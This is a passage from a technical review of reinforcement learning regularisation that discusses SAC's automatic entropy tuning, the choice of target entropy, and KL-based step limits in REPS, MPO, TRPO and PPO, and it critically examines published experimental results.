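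In this example, an agent visits two states equally often and has two actions in each. The better action is worth 4 more than the other in the first state and 0.5 more in the second. The table compares a shared temperature of 1 with a rule that forces both states to have the same entropy. Both methods have the same average entropy, and the loss is measured against always choosing the better action.

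| State | Entropy, shared α | Expected loss, shared α | Entropy, forced equal | Expected loss, forced equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Gap of 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Forcing equal entropy more than doubles the loss, because the agent then makes serious mistakes in the state where the choice is clear. Only the batch average of the entropy enters the gradient of SAC's temperature update, so the update does not enforce the same entropy in all states, although *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises SAC for doing so.

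### The evidence from 2018

Haarnoja and colleagues tested two versions of SAC, each with five random seeds, on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym and on a humanoid with 21 action dimensions. One version used a fixed temperature tuned separately for each task. The other adjusted α automatically, using the same settings on every task and calculating its target from the number of action dimensions. The automatic version did well on every task, and SAC as a whole matched the competing algorithms on the easier tasks and clearly beat them on the harder ones. In the companion paper, Haarnoja and colleagues report that the automatic version performed about as well as the tuned one, or better, on four of the Gym tasks.

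They also measured how sensitive each version is to its main setting. The fixed-temperature version did well on all the benchmark tasks they tried at reward scales between about 1 and 10, so one well-chosen value could have worked for all of them. This makes the benchmarks a fairly easy test of automatic tuning. A simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, is a harder test because it needed a reward scale about a hundred times larger. But the range of good target entropies was essentially the same on Minitaur as on the benchmarks. The automatic version learned to walk with the benchmark settings, while the fixed version needed a search over temperatures that used about ten times as much data.

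On HalfCheetah, the controller brought entropy to its target, −13 in this case, early in training and kept it there. With a fixed temperature, entropy drifted down as the Q-values grew.

On the physical Minitaur, the method learned to walk in about two hours, or 400 attempts. The robot then coped with a slope, wooden blocks and steps, although it had trained only on flat ground. A three-fingered robotic hand learned to turn a valve to a set position from camera images in 20 hours. Given the valve's position directly, it took three hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO. These experiments show that the method can work on hardware without a search for α. Neither included a version with a fixed temperature, so they don't show how much of the success is due to the tuning.

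Together, the 2018 results are good evidence that a target entropy is easier to set than a temperature, but much weaker evidence that holding entropy constant for a whole run is best. *Meta-SAC* (2020) found that under automatic tuning, log α levels off after a few learning steps. Its method, which adjusts α using a gradient computed through the learning process, brought α almost to zero late in training and did much better on the Humanoid task.

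In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) study control problems that need very precise actions, such as flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics, where SAC failed and PPO succeeded. Automatic temperature tuning helped in some of their tasks, but SAC still did not outperform PPO.

In a small example from the same paper, the agent first chooses between a good and a bad state. In the good state, one tenth of the action range gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20, while in the bad state every action gives −1. At α = 1 and a discount of 0.99, the soft value of the good state is about −0.62 and that of the bad state about −0.30. The bad state has the higher value because all its actions are equally acceptable, so the agent can collect the full entropy bonus. SAC chose the bad state, but the ranking reverses once α falls below about 0.86. Automatic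 tuning would find such a temperature only if the target entropy happened to lead there, since the update for α uses the policy's entropy and not its return.

### Targets that the policy cannot meet

If the target entropy is higher than any policy can reach, the gradient stays negative and α grows without limit. At 0.0003 per step, log α rises by 30 in 100,000 steps, which multiplies α by about 10¹³. The reward then has practically no influence on the policy.

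Changing the units of the actions can make the entropy target impossible to reach. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a single action that ranges from −0.005 to 0.005. Its maximum entropy is the logarithm of the range's width, log 0.01, or about −4.6 nats, so a target of −1 is impossible. When they rescaled the actions in the DeepMind control suite, a set of simulated tasks, infeasible targets led to very high temperatures and a failure to learn. At a range of ±0.1, for instance, the maximum is −1.6 nats per dimension, which is still below the usual target of −1. When the actions range from −1 to 1, the maximum is 0.69, so the usual target is well within reach.

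If the target is lower than any entropy the policy reaches, α shrinks toward zero. Zero is the correct value here, as it is for the coefficient on a KL constraint that does not bind. A negative target always has this effect when actions are discrete, because discrete entropy is never negative. The agent then explores only as much as it would without an entropy bonus.

A very small α also recovers slowly if circumstances change. Going from one millionth back to 0.1 takes about 38,000 steps. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, prevents this by keeping α at or above 0.018.

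The temperature can also fall too far when the target is feasible. Suppose rewards are rare and the critic has not yet learned to tell actions apart. The policy stays close to uniform and its entropy stays well above the target, so α falls at every step, from 1 to about 0.0025 after 20,000 updates. Once α is smaller than the random errors in the critic's estimates, the policy starts to concentrate on actions that look better only by chance. This could explain why *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) found that automatic adjustment sometimes made entropy collapse early when an agent learned from images. The paper replaced SAC with DDPG, which has no entropy term and explores by adding noise to its actions, and reduced that noise on a fixed schedule.

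An agent can also meet the entropy target without seeing a wide range of states. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, trained a simulated arm with automatic tuning but without returning it to its starting position every 50 steps. In most of the ten runs, the agent learned much more slowly or not at all, often because the arm stayed still or got stuck at a joint limit. Raising the policy's entropy whenever performance stalled or declined recovered much of the loss on several tasks. This remedy uses information about performance, which the standard update for α does not.

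### Stability while everything is learning

The temperature α and the policy form a feedback loop. For a policy proportional to exp(Q/α), the derivative of entropy with respect to log α is the variance of Q/α under that policy. Variance is never negative, so raising α either increases entropy or leaves it unchanged. If the policy responded at once, small steps would bring α smoothly to the right value.

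In practice, the policy needs many updates to respond to a change in α, and α keeps moving in the meantime, so entropy can overshoot the target and swing back before settling. The critic adds a second delay, and together the delays can make the swings grow if α learns too fast relative to the networks. When the critic is nearly flat, the variance is close to zero and changing α barely affects entropy, which is why α drifts so far in the sparse-reward case above.

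Changing α also changes what the critic has to learn. The critic's regression target is

r + γ( Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) )

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. With an entropy of −6, α = 0.2 and a discount of 0.99, future entropy terms contribute about −120 to every Q-value. If α halves, that contribution becomes −60, and the critic must raise all its estimates by 60 even though neither the task nor the policy has changed. An equal shift would not affect the policy, but a network learns the shift gradually and unevenly, and the uneven part does affect it.

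Zhan and colleagues solve this by training separate critics for reward and entropy. Neither critic's regression target contains α, which enters only when the policy update combines the two. They also apply the entropy target to discounted entropy over the whole future instead of single-step entropy. On the Humanoid task, over five seeds, their baseline scored 10,829. Making the entropy target 20 times more negative raised the score to 11,455, adding separate critics then raised it to 11,786, and switching to discounted entropy finally raised it to 12,542. The separate critics added 331 points, which is less than the standard deviation of about 400 between seeds, while the lower entropy target added nearly twice as much. On this task, the moving regression target seems to be a minor problem.

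*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* found that, in a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, SAC learned to push a box much less well than a variant that left entropy out of its value estimates. Subtracting the running average of the entropy bonus from the bonus closed most of the gap. These tasks have no terminal states, so the bonus could not have affected episode length, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to changes in the average bonus.

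### The missing target term

In the constrained problem, each step contributes α(−log π − h), where h is the target entropy, but SAC's soft Q-function includes only −α log π. In *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment*, Ben You (2023) calls leaving out −αh an error and adds the term to the recursion. According to the paper, without it Q-values are too high when h is positive and too low when h is negative, which makes the policy too sharp or too flat and disturbs exploration.

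The critique's algebra for the added term is right, but its argument about exploration is wrong. With α fixed and episodes of fixed length, −αh acts like a constant added to every reward, which does not change the optimal policy. Kleuker and colleagues make the general point that shifting the critic by an amount that depends only on the state leaves SAC's policy gradient unchanged. The 2018 derivation also accounts for the term by keeping it as a constant outside the Q-function, although one line gives it the wrong sign. The critique's only experiment is a single-seed comparison on a pendulum task, which is too little to show an effect.

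Like any constant reward, −αh matters when the policy can affect how long an episode lasts. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three action dimensions, earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays up, plus a reward for speed. With a target entropy of h = −3 and α = 0.2, the entropy term averages −0.6 per step. This cancels more than half of the reward for staying up, so the policy loses less return by falling. Including −αh would add 0.6 per step and bring the average back to zero. The average would be about zero at any temperature, so the critic's regression target would also not shift much when α changes.

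Some algorithms already shift the entropy reward so that it is zero when entropy is at its target, as *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) does. Subtracting the running average of the bonus, as in the box-pushing experiment, has nearly the same effect once entropy is on target. On four standard locomotion tasks, including Hopper, SAC with this average subtracted learned about as fast as ordinary SAC and beat it only on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah is the only one of the four that never ends early, so the gain there cannot come from correcting a bias toward shorter episodes.

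## Where the target entropy comes from

With automatic tuning, the designer chooses a target entropy instead of α. For continuous actions, the common default is minus one nat per action dimension, which Haarnoja and colleagues used in 2018. This rule has no derivation, and Mohammadpour and colleagues call it a heuristic.

### What the default means

The entropy of a continuous policy depends on probability densities, so it can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, which is zero at a width of 1 and negative below that. An entropy of −1 nat corresponds to a width of 0.37, or to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.09. If actions range from −1 to 1, the uniform distribution covers 18% of the range. A Gaussian policy with this standard deviation and a mean torque of 0.5 would apply a torque between 0.32 and 0.68 about 95% of the time.

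The target applies to the total entropy over all action dimensions, so the policy can divide its randomness unevenly. With two dimensions and a target of −2, for example, one action could be uniform over its whole range (0.69 nats) if the other had an entropy of −2.69, equal to that of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.016. This helps when some joints need more precision than others, for the same reason that averaging entropy over states helps.

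### Dependence on the units of the actions

A width of 0.37 is a small part of some action ranges but is wider than others, such as the range from −0.005 to 0.005 in the previous section. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the maximum entropy for that range as −2 instead of −4.6, apparently because they used a base-10 logarithm. The default target is higher than both values, so no policy on that range can reach it.

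Their alternative sets the target to 0.77 times an upper entropy plus 0.23 times a lower one. The upper entropy is that of a uniform policy over the whole action range. The entropy of a continuous policy has no minimum, so for the lower value they use the entropy of a uniform distribution of width 0.001, which they regard as deterministic for practical purposes. The table applies both rules to a single action dimension. The "share" columns give the fraction of the range that a uniform policy would cover at the target entropy.

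| Action range | Maximum entropy | Share at the default target of −1 | Interpolated target | Share at the interpolated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 2.08 | 5% | 0.01 | 13% |
| ±1 | 0.69 | 18% | −1.06 | 17% |
| ±0.25 | −0.69 | 74% | −2.12 | 24% |
| ±0.1 | −1.61 | unreachable | −2.83 | 30% |
| ±0.005 | −4.61 | unreachable | −5.14 | 59% |

The interpolated target is reachable in every row, but it still depends on the units because the lower width stays at 0.001 when the range changes. If the whole range were narrower than 0.001, this target would also be unreachable. Either making the lower width a fixed fraction of the range or rescaling all actions to run from −1 to 1 before applying the default would solve the problem. Rescaling gives a share of 18% whatever the original units.

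The interpolation also doesn't determine how random a policy should be. Mohammadpour and colleagues chose 0.77 because it gives results similar to the default when actions range from −1 to 1. They recommend it as a starting point and suggest tuning it as one would a temperature.

They compared the two targets on the DeepMind control suite and report the results as learning curves, without a table of scores. The default target failed where it was unreachable, as described earlier. In another setting, the two targets performed about equally because both led to a very low temperature. The experiments are therefore good evidence against unreachable targets, but they don't help much in choosing among reachable ones.

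### When the number of actions varies

The maximum entropy over n discrete actions is log n, so a state with more actions offers a larger entropy bonus. Mohammadpour and colleagues illustrate this with a small undiscounted problem. The agent can finish directly or pass through an extra state, where it chooses among n equivalent actions and then finishes. Both routes earn the same reward, but the extra state adds an entropy bonus of α log n. The agent therefore takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1), or 10% when n is 9. Changing α doesn't change this probability, because the bonus is proportional to α and the agent divides each route's value by α when choosing between them.

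To solve this, they divide the temperature in each state by the regulariser's range, the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. For entropy with n actions, the range is log n. The bonus in the extra state is then at most α for any n, and the agent takes the direct route one time in three.

A KL penalty toward a uniform policy would remove the remaining preference. The penalty's minimum is zero in every state, so having more actions gives the extra state no advantage, and the agent takes each route half the time. An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to this penalty only if every state has the same number of actions.

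A larger test uses grids with several dimensions. The agent starts in one corner, moves one step along one dimension at a time, and loses 1 per step until it reaches the opposite corner. At a temperature of 0.4 and a discount of 0.99, ordinary soft Q-learning, which derives its policy directly from soft Q-values, took extremely long to finish in more than six dimensions. This is because a grid with d dimensions has 2d actions, so a uniform policy earns an entropy bonus of 0.4 log 2d per step. The bonus is 0.99 in six dimensions and 1.06 in seven, where it exceeds the penalty for each step and makes wandering more rewarding than finishing. Dividing the bonus by log 2d limits it to at most 0.4, so finishing is worthwhile in any number of dimensions.

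The same paper reports a more realistic experiment, in which an agent builds molecules by joining fragments and the number of possible additions depends on the molecule so far. Ordinary soft Q-learning with a fixed temperature favoured states with many options. The scaled version reached a higher median reward than both the ordinary version and a GFlowNet, which samples molecules in proportion to their predicted quality.

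These results support scaling the temperature when the number of actions differs between states, because no single temperature can correct for that difference. If every state has the same number of actions, dividing α by log n only changes it by a constant factor, and the designer still has to choose the unscaled value. In the control suite, scaling a fixed temperature of 0.25 did no harm and often helped, although the learners remained sensitive to the action range.

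### Targets for discrete actions

A negative target is useless for discrete actions, so Christodoulou's 2019 discrete-action version of SAC sets the target to 98% of the maximum entropy. In *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor–Critic*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021) compared this default with targets of 50% and 1% of the maximum on 23 Atari games and the simulated landing task LunarLander.

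The table shows the policy each target implies for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, assuming that one action is the most likely and the others are equally likely. The last column gives the number of tasks on which each target had the highest average score of the study's four methods. The fourth method, which gradually lowers the target, had the highest average on the remaining eight tasks.

| Target | Entropy with nine actions | Probability of the favourite action | Tasks on which it scored best |
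|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of maximum | 2.15 | 21% | 5 |
| 50% of maximum | 1.10 | 74% | 8 |
| 1% of maximum | 0.02 | 99.8% | 3 |

The 98% target leaves the policy close to random, since a uniform policy would already take each action 11% of the time. In LunarLander it scored −218, compared with 187 for the 50% target. Xu and colleagues argue that most environments have no good policy with so much entropy. A very low target instead makes the policy nearly deterministic while the critic is still poor, and a network that has become very confident in an action is slow to change.

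A low target can also be unreachable. In Ms. Pac-Man, entropy levelled off near 0.1, well above the 1% target of 0.02, because some actions have almost the same effect and the agent has no reason to prefer one of them. The temperature then kept falling exponentially. This did not happen in BattleZone, where entropy could fall almost to zero. The lowest useful target therefore depends on how many of the available actions are interchangeable, and can't be worked out from the number of actions alone.

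An alternative is to anneal the target entropy, starting from the maximum entropy. When the moving average of the policy's entropy stays within 0.01 of the target and its standard deviation stays below 0.05, the algorithm multiplies the target by 0.9. A policy that learns slowly therefore keeps a high target for longer. Seven cuts bring the target just below half the maximum, and 44 bring it to 1% of the maximum. In Ms. Pac-Man, this worked much better than lowering the target on a fixed schedule, under which the temperature α became extremely high early in training.

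The paper concludes that annealing outperforms every constant target because it leads on 8 of the 24 tasks. But in its table of scores, the constant 50% target also leads on 8. In a direct comparison, annealing beats the 50% target on 13 tasks and loses on 11. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 4,718 against 4,717 in Krull, where the 1% target came second. With only three runs per task, the evidence favours annealing over the 98% default but not over a moderate constant.

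Annealing can also do badly, as in Crazy Climber, where it scored 4 and the almost random policy with the 98% target scored 3,561. Most scores were low for every method after the study's limit of a million interactions. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the best average was −20.4.

Annealing replaces the choice of a final entropy with a rule for how fast to lower the target. The rule has its own settings, including the cut of 10% and the two thresholds. Varying the threshold on the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.07 changed how quickly the target fell but had little effect on the score, so these settings may be easier to choose than a constant target. However, the rule has no stopping point, so it keeps lowering the target until the policy's entropy can no longer match it, and α then falls toward zero.

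### Why tasks prefer different targets

The best target varies even after adjusting for units and the number of dimensions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested targets from −2 to 1 nat per dimension on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant in *Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic*. Their algorithm divides each action dimension into 20 intervals and converts the probabilities into densities, so its targets are comparable with SAC's.

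Targets from −2 to 0 all worked reasonably well. Hopper did better with higher targets, and Walker2d and Ant with lower ones. A uniform policy with entropy 0 covers half the range from −1 to 1, while one with entropy −2 covers 7%. This wide range of usable targets helps explain why the default of −1 often works. A second algorithm in the same paper, which chooses actions by a softmax over learned values, did best with a target of 0 on all four tasks tested, so the best target can depend on the algorithm as well as the task.

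A target of 1 failed on all three of the first algorithm's tasks. No policy can reach that target, because the entropy of actions between −1 and 1 is at most 0.69 nats per dimension. The temperature would therefore rise to the algorithm's upper limit of about 7.4 and stay there. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to excessive exploration. The paper gives the default target as −1 in one place and −1.5 in another, so the details of these experiments need some caution.

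No rule that sets the target entropy from the number of dimensions alone can suit every task. Near a smooth peak, the Q-value falls by about kx²/2 when an action misses the best value by x, where k measures how sharp the peak is. A Gaussian policy centred on the peak therefore loses kσ²/2 on average in each dimension, where σ is its standard deviation. The default fixes σ at about 0.09 on average regardless of k, so the policy loses more on tasks with sharper peaks.

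Suppose that an error of 0.5 reduces return by one unit in one task, while an error of 0.1 does so in another. Then k is 8 in the first task and 200 in the second. The default target reduces return by about 0.03 units per dimension in the first task and 0.79 in the second, or 25 times as much. Whether the second task should have a lower target also depends on how much the learner gains from the extra exploration, and neither that gain nor the loss in return can be determined from the number of dimensions.

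### A budget for the whole trajectory

The method of Zhan and colleagues, which holds discounted future entropy to a budget, also starts from the default target. The budget is

ρ × h / (1 − γ)

where h is the usual target of minus one nat per dimension, γ is the discount and ρ is a multiplier that the designer sets. Dividing by 1 − γ converts an amount per step into a discounted total. With 17 dimensions and a discount of 0.99, the budget is −1,700 nats at ρ = 1 and −34,000 at ρ = 20.

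This changes which steps count toward the average, because the separate entropy critic estimates entropy over the states that the current policy will reach. The number is still an average entropy per step. The designer also has to choose ρ, for which Zhan and colleagues used two values. The table compares their algorithm with its baseline, a version of SAC whose critics learn the whole distribution of returns. Scores are averages over five runs.

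| Task | Action dimensions | Multiplier ρ | Baseline | Trajectory budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17 | 20 | 10,829 | 12,542 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 20 | 6,424 | 7,780 |
| Ant | 8 | 1 | 7,086 | 8,640 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1 | 17,025 | 17,904 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 3,660 | 3,901 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 1 | 137.6 | 149.3 |
| Reacher | 2 | 1 | −3.1 | −2.9 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 1 | 1 | 9,360 | 9,360 |

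The new algorithm matches or beats the baseline on every task, although the difference on Hopper is smaller than the spread between runs. The 22% gain on Ant is the best evidence for the method itself, because the experiments on Ant used ρ = 1 and the usual per-step target.

On Humanoid, about two thirds of the new algorithm's improvement over the baseline came from raising the multiplier ρ from 1 to 20. At ρ = 1 the algorithm scored 11,382, 553 points above the baseline, and raising ρ to 20 added another 1,160. The score was lower at both ρ = 10 (12,118) and ρ = 30 (11,747) than at ρ = 20. A multiplier of 20 also helped the baseline, but only about half as much.

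Zhan and colleagues raised ρ for Humanoid and Walker2d because, they say, these tasks have relatively many dimensions and their robots fall over easily when actions are too random. Walker2d has fewer action dimensions than Ant and as many as HalfCheetah, so the number of dimensions doesn't justify the choice. Falling over is a better reason, but Hopper can also fall and its ρ stayed at 1. A designer could not use this explanation to work out the right multiplier for a new task.

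At ρ = 20, the budget averages −20 nats per dimension. A Gaussian with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, too small to affect a robot. A policy that squashes its actions into a fixed range can also reach entropies this low by pushing them very close to the limits. Either way, the policy is practically deterministic, so the target no longer represents a useful amount of exploration. If entropy stays above the budget, the temperature falls toward zero, so the benefit on Humanoid may come largely from removing the entropy bonus as training proceeds. The lower score at ρ = 30 doesn't fit this explanation well, because the bonus should disappear there too.

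The paper's theory does not show how to choose ρ either. It compares the constrained policy with the optimal policy under an ordinary entropy bonus with temperature α. If that optimal policy has return R and entropy H, the constrained policy's return is at most R + α(H − budget). This upper limit keeps rising as the budget falls, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher return, so the limit can't identify the best budget.

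### A budget on how selective an update is

Ma and colleagues avoid the entropy of the policy altogether, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion policy. For each state, their GeMPO algorithm samples 64 actions from the current policy and gives actions with higher Q-values more weight in the next update. A coefficient λ controls how unequal the weights w are. The algorithm adjusts λ to keep the KL divergence between these weights and equal weights close to a budget κ:

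KL = log 64 − H(w)

With a budget of κ = 2, the weights have the same entropy as equal weights on about 9 of the 64 actions, because 64 × exp(−2) is 8.7. The budgets of 1.5 for Ant and 2.5 for Hopper correspond to about 14 and 5 actions. This interpretation doesn't depend on the units of the actions or need correcting for the number of dimensions. The number of samples matters only if it is small. With seven samples, the divergence can't exceed log 7, or 1.95, so a budget of 2 could never bind.

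The designer still has to decide how selective each update should be. Ma and colleagues conclude that their budget needs tuning in each new domain, although it is easier to understand than a temperature and the search can cover a narrow range of values.

κ limits how strongly one update favours the best of the current policy's own actions, whereas SAC's target limits how predictable the policy may become. Each update starts from the result of the last one, so the policy can keep narrowing even if every update stays within the budget. GeMPO's settings also include additive noise of 0.2, another amount of randomness set by hand.

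### Learning the temperature without a target

*Meta-SAC* removes the entropy target and learns α from performance, using a general technique called a meta-gradient. The algorithm updates the policy at the current α, evaluates the updated policy, and calculates how a slightly different α would have changed that evaluation. It then moves α in the direction that improves the result.

Of the alternatives here, this method comes closest to removing the hand-set number, because it uses information about return that an entropy target lacks. However, it requires a way to evaluate the updated policy, and an evaluation that relies on the critic is subject to the critic's errors. Looking only one update ahead is also likely to set α too low, because a random action can reduce return immediately, while a discovery it leads to may not improve the policy until thousands of updates later.

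This bias could explain why the temperature in *Meta-SAC* fell to near zero late in training on Humanoid. But *Meta-SAC* performed well on that task, and Zhan and colleagues got better results with a much lower target entropy, which suggests that the default target is too high for Humanoid.

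## Limits on how far each update may move the policy

Besides entropy and KL from a fixed reference, many algorithms control step KL, the divergence between the policies before and after an update. Step KL controls how fast the policy changes, while KL from the reference controls how far it moves in total. Below, the weight on step KL is written η to distinguish it from β.

In the three-action example, suppose each update maximises expected reward minus 10 times the step KL. The old policy serves as the reference, so each update multiplies each probability by exp(r/10) and renormalises. No single update moves the policy by more than 0.004 nats. But ten updates multiply the original probabilities by exp(r), which gives the policy for β = 1, 0.34 nats from the starting policy. After 20 updates the policy matches the row for β = 0.5, and after 100 the third action has a probability of 99.99%.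 In general, n exact updates lead to the policy that a KL coefficient of η/n would select, so with a larger η the policy needs more updates to reach the same point.

Fixing the KL of each update doesn't determine how far the policy ends up from where it started. For a Gaussian policy with constant spread, KL grows with the square of the distance the mean has moved. A hundred updates of 0.01 nats each therefore take the policy 100 nats from its start if they all move the mean in the same direction, but only about 1 nat on average if their directions are random.

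Step limits also serve a different purpose from reference penalties. Each update relies on estimates from data that the old policy collected, and these estimates become less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one. A step limit may therefore be useful even if the reward is perfect, and its best size depends on how quickly the estimates lose accuracy.

### Solving for the weight on step KL

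Relative entropy policy search (REPS) lets the designer choose a limit in nats and calculates η from it. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, apply the limit to the joint distribution of states and actions, comparing the new policy's distribution with the one in the data. The solution is again a tilted policy. For a single decision, η is the value that minimises the dual function

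g(η) = ηε + η log Σ π_old(a) exp( r(a)/η )

where ε is the limit. The slope of g equals ε minus the KL divergence of the tilted policy, so the minimum is where the divergence equals the limit. In the three-action example, a limit of 0.01 nats gives an η of about 5. As with SAC's target entropy, doubling all rewards only doubles the coefficient.

The function g is convex and can be estimated using samples from the old policy, so a standard optimiser can find its minimum. REPS can therefore solve for η before updating the policy, whereas SAC has to adjust α gradually as the policy changes.

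The designer still sets ε. Peters and colleagues note that its size depends on the problem and the number of samples, and that very large values can destroy the policy. With few samples, strongly favouring high-reward actions puts most of the weight on those that did well by luck. REPS beat tuned policy-gradient methods on three small test problems, but results on a simulated table-tennis robot were mixed. When the initial policy returned about 24% of balls, learning could stall at about 39% because the policy settled too early despite the step limit. A better initial policy led to success rates of up to 59%.

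*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar dual function with neural networks. It replaces a fixed coefficient with a limit on the KL because the relative scale of reward and KL is arbitrary. In each iteration, the algorithm samples actions from the current policy and weights them by exp(Q/η), then trains the policy network to imitate the weighted actions. In principle η minimises the dual exactly, but the implementation takes one gradient step per batch.

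MPO has three limits. The weighting stage may move the policy by up to 0.1 nats, and the imitation stage allows 0.1 nats for changes in the mean of the Gaussian policy but only 0.0001 for changes in its covariance. The covariance limit is much smaller so that the policy can shift quickly without losing its randomness. In one dimension, 0.0001 nats allows the standard deviation to change by about 1% per iteration, so it could still halve in about 70 iterations.

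Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same limits on all 18 tasks of the DeepMind control suite. They also tested a related algorithm with a hand-set entropy weight in place of the KL limit. It performed well with the right weight, but that weight differed between tasks, even though every task is scored from 0 to 1,000. The same KL limits worked reasonably well on five Atari games, where MPO beat the standard DQN algorithm on two and did worse on three. In *SPO* (2024), which solves a similar dual, one limit also worked in every environment tested. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, since the budgets in GeMPO needed tuning by task.

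### A coefficient derived from theory

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) started from a penalty whose coefficient comes from a proof. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, consider L, an estimate of the new policy's return that assumes it visits the same states as the old one. They prove that

return of new policy ≥ L − C × (largest KL in any state), where C = 4 A_max γ / (1 − γ)²

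Here γ is the discount factor and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action. An update that maximises the right-hand side can't reduce the return if the advantages are exact. C also adapts to the reward scale, because doubling every reward doubles A_max.

But C is too large to be useful. At a discount of 0.99 it is 39,600 times A_max. The estimate L adds up advantages over an effective horizon of 100 steps, so the penalty is equivalent to about 396 A_max per step. Even if every action had an advantage of plus or minus A_max, the best update would move the policy by only 1/(2 × 396²), or about 0.000003 nats. At a discount of 0.999 the step would be a hundred times smaller. C is this large because the proof has to cover the worst case, in which small changes to the policy lead it into much worse states, and most updates are far from that case.

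Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit on the average step KL over states, because a separate limit for every state is impractical. They used 0.01 nats in all their locomotion experiments, about 3,000 times the step that the theory allows in the calculation above. The derivation explains why to limit step KL, but it does not determine the value 0.01. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a worst-case guarantee for the averaged limit. The guaranteed bound depends on the limit, so the designer still has to choose one.

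The TRPO experiments compared the KL limit with the natural policy gradient, which uses a fixed coefficient instead. Its step size was the best found in a search over factors of three. The natural policy gradient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward, whereas TRPO solved all four tasks.

### PPO's adaptive penalty

TRPO's constrained update is complicated to compute, and PPO replaces it with ordinary gradient steps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe two versions, one with clipping and one with an adaptive penalty. In the penalty version, each update maximises estimated reward minus η times the step KL. The algorithm then measures the average step KL, d, and compares it with a target:

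- if d is less than the target divided by 1.5, it halves η;
- if d is more than 1.5 times the target, it doubles η;
- otherwise it leaves η unchanged.

The new η applies from the next update. With a target of 0.01 nats, η stays the same while d is between 0.0067 and 0.015. The rule can change η by a factor of about 1,000 in ten updates. RLHF controllers later used a version of this rule for the KL from a fixed reference policy.

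The rule can also overshoot. If each update reached the optimum of its penalised objective, the KL of a small step would be proportional to 1/η², so doubling η would divide the KL by four. The band's upper edge is only 2.25 times its lower edge, so a policy moving 0.02 nats per update would jump over the band to 0.005, then return to 0.02, and so on. Real updates stop short of the optimum, which reduces this effect, and Schulman and colleagues report that updates whose KL is far from the target are rare. They chose the constants 1.5 and 2 by judgement and found the algorithm not very sensitive to them.

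They compared the versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. On their scale, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task.

| Method | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | −0.39 |
| Fixed penalty | η = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed penalty | η = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty | η = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed penalty | η = 10 | 0.69 |
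| Adaptive penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Clipping | ratio within 0.1 of 1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ratio within 0.2 of 1 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ratio within 0.3 of 1 | 0.70 |

Some limit is clearly necessary, although the negative score without one is due to a single task, HalfCheetah. The evidence for adapting η is much weaker. The best adaptive setting scores only 0.02 higher than the best fixed one, and fixed values from 1 to 10 all score about the same. These results fit poorly with the paper's statement that a fixed coefficient is not enough. Clipping has the highest score, but widening its range from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score more than switching to either kind of penalty does.

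Clipping is a form of adaptive penalty. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that its gradient is identical to that of a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero while the ratio is inside the clipping range. When the ratio leaves the range in the direction the advantage favours, the coefficient jumps to the value that cancels the reward term. Clipping and the equivalent penalty produced indistinguishable learning curves on five control tasks. The penalty therefore adjusts automatically to the size of the advantage, and the designer sets only the width of the range.

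### Penalties against constraints in a large study

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to measure the effect of such design choices. One experiment compared a fixed penalty, a constraint with an automatically adjusted multiplier, and no regulariser. The penalised or constrained quantities included entropy, step KL in either direction, and KL from a fixed Gaussian. For each robot, they sampled 4,000 random configurations and trained three agents with each.

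No regulariser helped much on four of the five robots. On HalfCheetah, every constraint helped, especially the one on entropy, but the choice of threshold made little difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from the strong penalty at the start of training, before the multiplier had adjusted. Their settings are consistent with this explanation, since the multiplier started at 1 and the largest fixed entropy weight they tried was 0.003, so no run with a fixed entropy penalty began with a comparably strong one.

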